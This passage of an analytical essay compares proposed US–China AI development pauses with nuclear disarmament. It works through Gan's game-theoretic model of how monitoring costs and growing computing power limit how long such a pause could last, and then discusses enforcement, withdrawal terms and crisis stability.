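Under either AI proposal, the signatories would automatically hold something like a virtual arsenal, because they would keep working models, monitored data centers and trained staff. Ritchie expects governments to tire of funding a nuclear reserve, but the AI equivalent would earn money, because customers would pay for the chips and many of the engineers.

The dispute over weapons laboratories would also recur with AI, and it would be harder to settle. Gan assumes that both countries stop research that makes AI more capable while they continue research that makes it safer. But the same people could do both on the same models, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. An inspector who found a busy safety laboratory would learn even less about a government's intentions than one who found a busy warhead laboratory, because safety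 research would be part of the treaty.

Abolition is meant to be permanent, whereas most plans for AI restraint include a way to end it. Finke warns that developers who doubt governments will renew a fixed-term pause could spend it preparing to race when it expires. He still recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set conditions for safe development. None of the comparable treaties he examined specifies when its purpose will be fulfilled.

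### Gan's agreement clock

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how long such a pause could last if both sides had to want it. He models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is copying what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

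If the leader stops, a simple version with steady research speeds gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion had supplied about 80 percent of the progress of a follower keeping pace six months behind, the follower would take about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Gan chose the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates and inferred the 80 percent from it, so nobody has measured this share. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up as models improve, the share is 81 percent. Rapid copying has some historical support. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and he expects AI secrets to leak about as fast.

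If both countries pause and the follower cheats, the leader can restart its own program, as long as it finds out in time. The catch-up time is therefore the leader's window to respond, much like the hidden work and warning time that make up a nuclear breakout. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, in arbitrary units: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances.

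More monitoring makes it likelier that inspectors catch a cheater within the window. If they make m findings a month on average and the window lasts w months, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw). A caught cheater ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. But each country pays 27m for the monitoring and gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will accept m above 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, the shortest window at which both would agree.

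The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months as companies buy more chips to serve customers. A secret program that started later would therefore have more chips and catch up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' declared models had not changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
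|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of monitoring heavily enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefits of cooperation, so both countries would rather race. Plan A, however, calls for a 60-month pause.

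How long the agreement could last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last through month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not start. With either a two-month delay in restarting or computing power that doubles every three months, the agreement could last only through month 10.9. If the treaty also obliged the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and last through month 25.5.

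More equal rivals have less time to reach an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to start at the assumed monitoring cost. But a less equal division of the benefits also makes agreement harder. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the limit would fall to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 at 60 percent. This matches the lesson of the Baruch Plan that the side expecting to stay behind has the least reason to comply.

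Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. He also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank in the same way, and a secret advance by the leader became decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the limit would be month 12.4. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and he counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. He leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets or targets. Some political scientists think this risk is why arms control is rare.

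The most doubtful assumption is that a follower wins as soon as it passes the frozen leader. By his own calculation, even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months of the pause, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to copy. So how soon the follower passes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example if the follower could exploit it immediately.

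Monitoring can also deter cheating without being likely to catch it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its payoffs as Gan supposes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

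Still, the window shrinks because computing power is left free to grow, whatever the invented payoffs. This is the clearest difference from nuclear disarmament, where time usually helps the enforcers. A treaty could slow the shrinking by capping the number of chips, but the cap would restrict customers as well as cheaters. Governments could also agree on short pauses. On these numbers, a pause of less than 12 months would end before a cheating follower could catch up, even if nobody detected the cheating. After two years of compliance, a renewal would have to be shorter than six months to give the same protection.

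### Enforcement

As with a nuclear breakout, governments would have to detect an AI breakout, decide what to do and act before it is complete. But the time available would keep getting shorter. Gan gives the example of a secret advance that begins a year into the pause and takes 8.6 months. Inspectors who found it after ten months would meet a one-year detection standard that suited the start of the pause, but they would be too late to stop the advance.

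The United States and China would have no higher authority to appeal to against each other. The MIRI draft puts the treaty under an executive council whose first members are those two countries, and presumably neither would vote to punish itself. Gan relies on the threat to resume development, which is a form of Schell's weaponless deterrence. Finke assumes that without physical means of control, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He mentions proposals under which the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. That would remove the delay in deciding, but a government would have to let its rival switch off machines its own economy uses.

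Leaving the agreement would be easy. Finke recommends four months' notice, one month more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. He reasons that a signatory might need to leave because an outsider was building a data center, and the fastest data center took about four months to build. But a signatory that wanted superintelligence could also use those four months to prepare lawfully.

Enforcement against smaller countries might resemble the treatment of Iran. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow states to escalate to disrupting a project. Data centers are conspicuous and hard to bury, so bombing might delay a chip-dependent project longer than it delayed Iran's nuclear program. But a finished model could survive, like the enriched uranium that survived the attacks of 2025, and it would be easier to save because its owners could send copies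 abroad before the first strike.

### Crisis stability

Something like the race to rearm that Schelling feared could happen in AI, especially between equals. If both countries pause at the same level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can work only if a small lead is not decisive. With his numbers, no agreement could start if six months of progress were enough to win. If winning took 12 months of progress, an agreement could last until month 12.4.

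Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction. Each power would refrain from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centers and other AI infrastructure. The threat might restrain an open race, but in Schelling's disarmed world, plans to attack a rival's plants made crises so dangerous. A government that believed an attack was coming would have a reason to disperse its chips, and its rival would have trouble telling dispersal from a breakout.

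The best reason to expect mutual restraint on frontier AI to be more stable than nuclear zero is that superintelligence might harm whoever built it. The winner of a race for superintelligence might lose control of it, whereas the winner of a race for the bomb has a weapon it can control. In the two-state example of a crisis at zero, a government refrained from rearming as long as it put the chance that its rival would rearm below 17 percent. If racing by either side exposed both to an additional loss of 10 units, that limit would rise to 55 percent.

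But the same danger can make cheating safer. Gan also tried the game with the risks in his own scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that discovered cheating then would rather fall behind than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk from racing would be low enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, the threat was believable from the start, but cooperation offered so little benefit that the agreement ended almost immediately.

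This makes disagreement about the danger a problem in itself. Suppose Washington believed that a race would probably destroy both countries, while Beijing thought the risk was small. Beijing could cheat, expecting Washington to be too frightened to respond. The same would be true if their beliefs were reversed.
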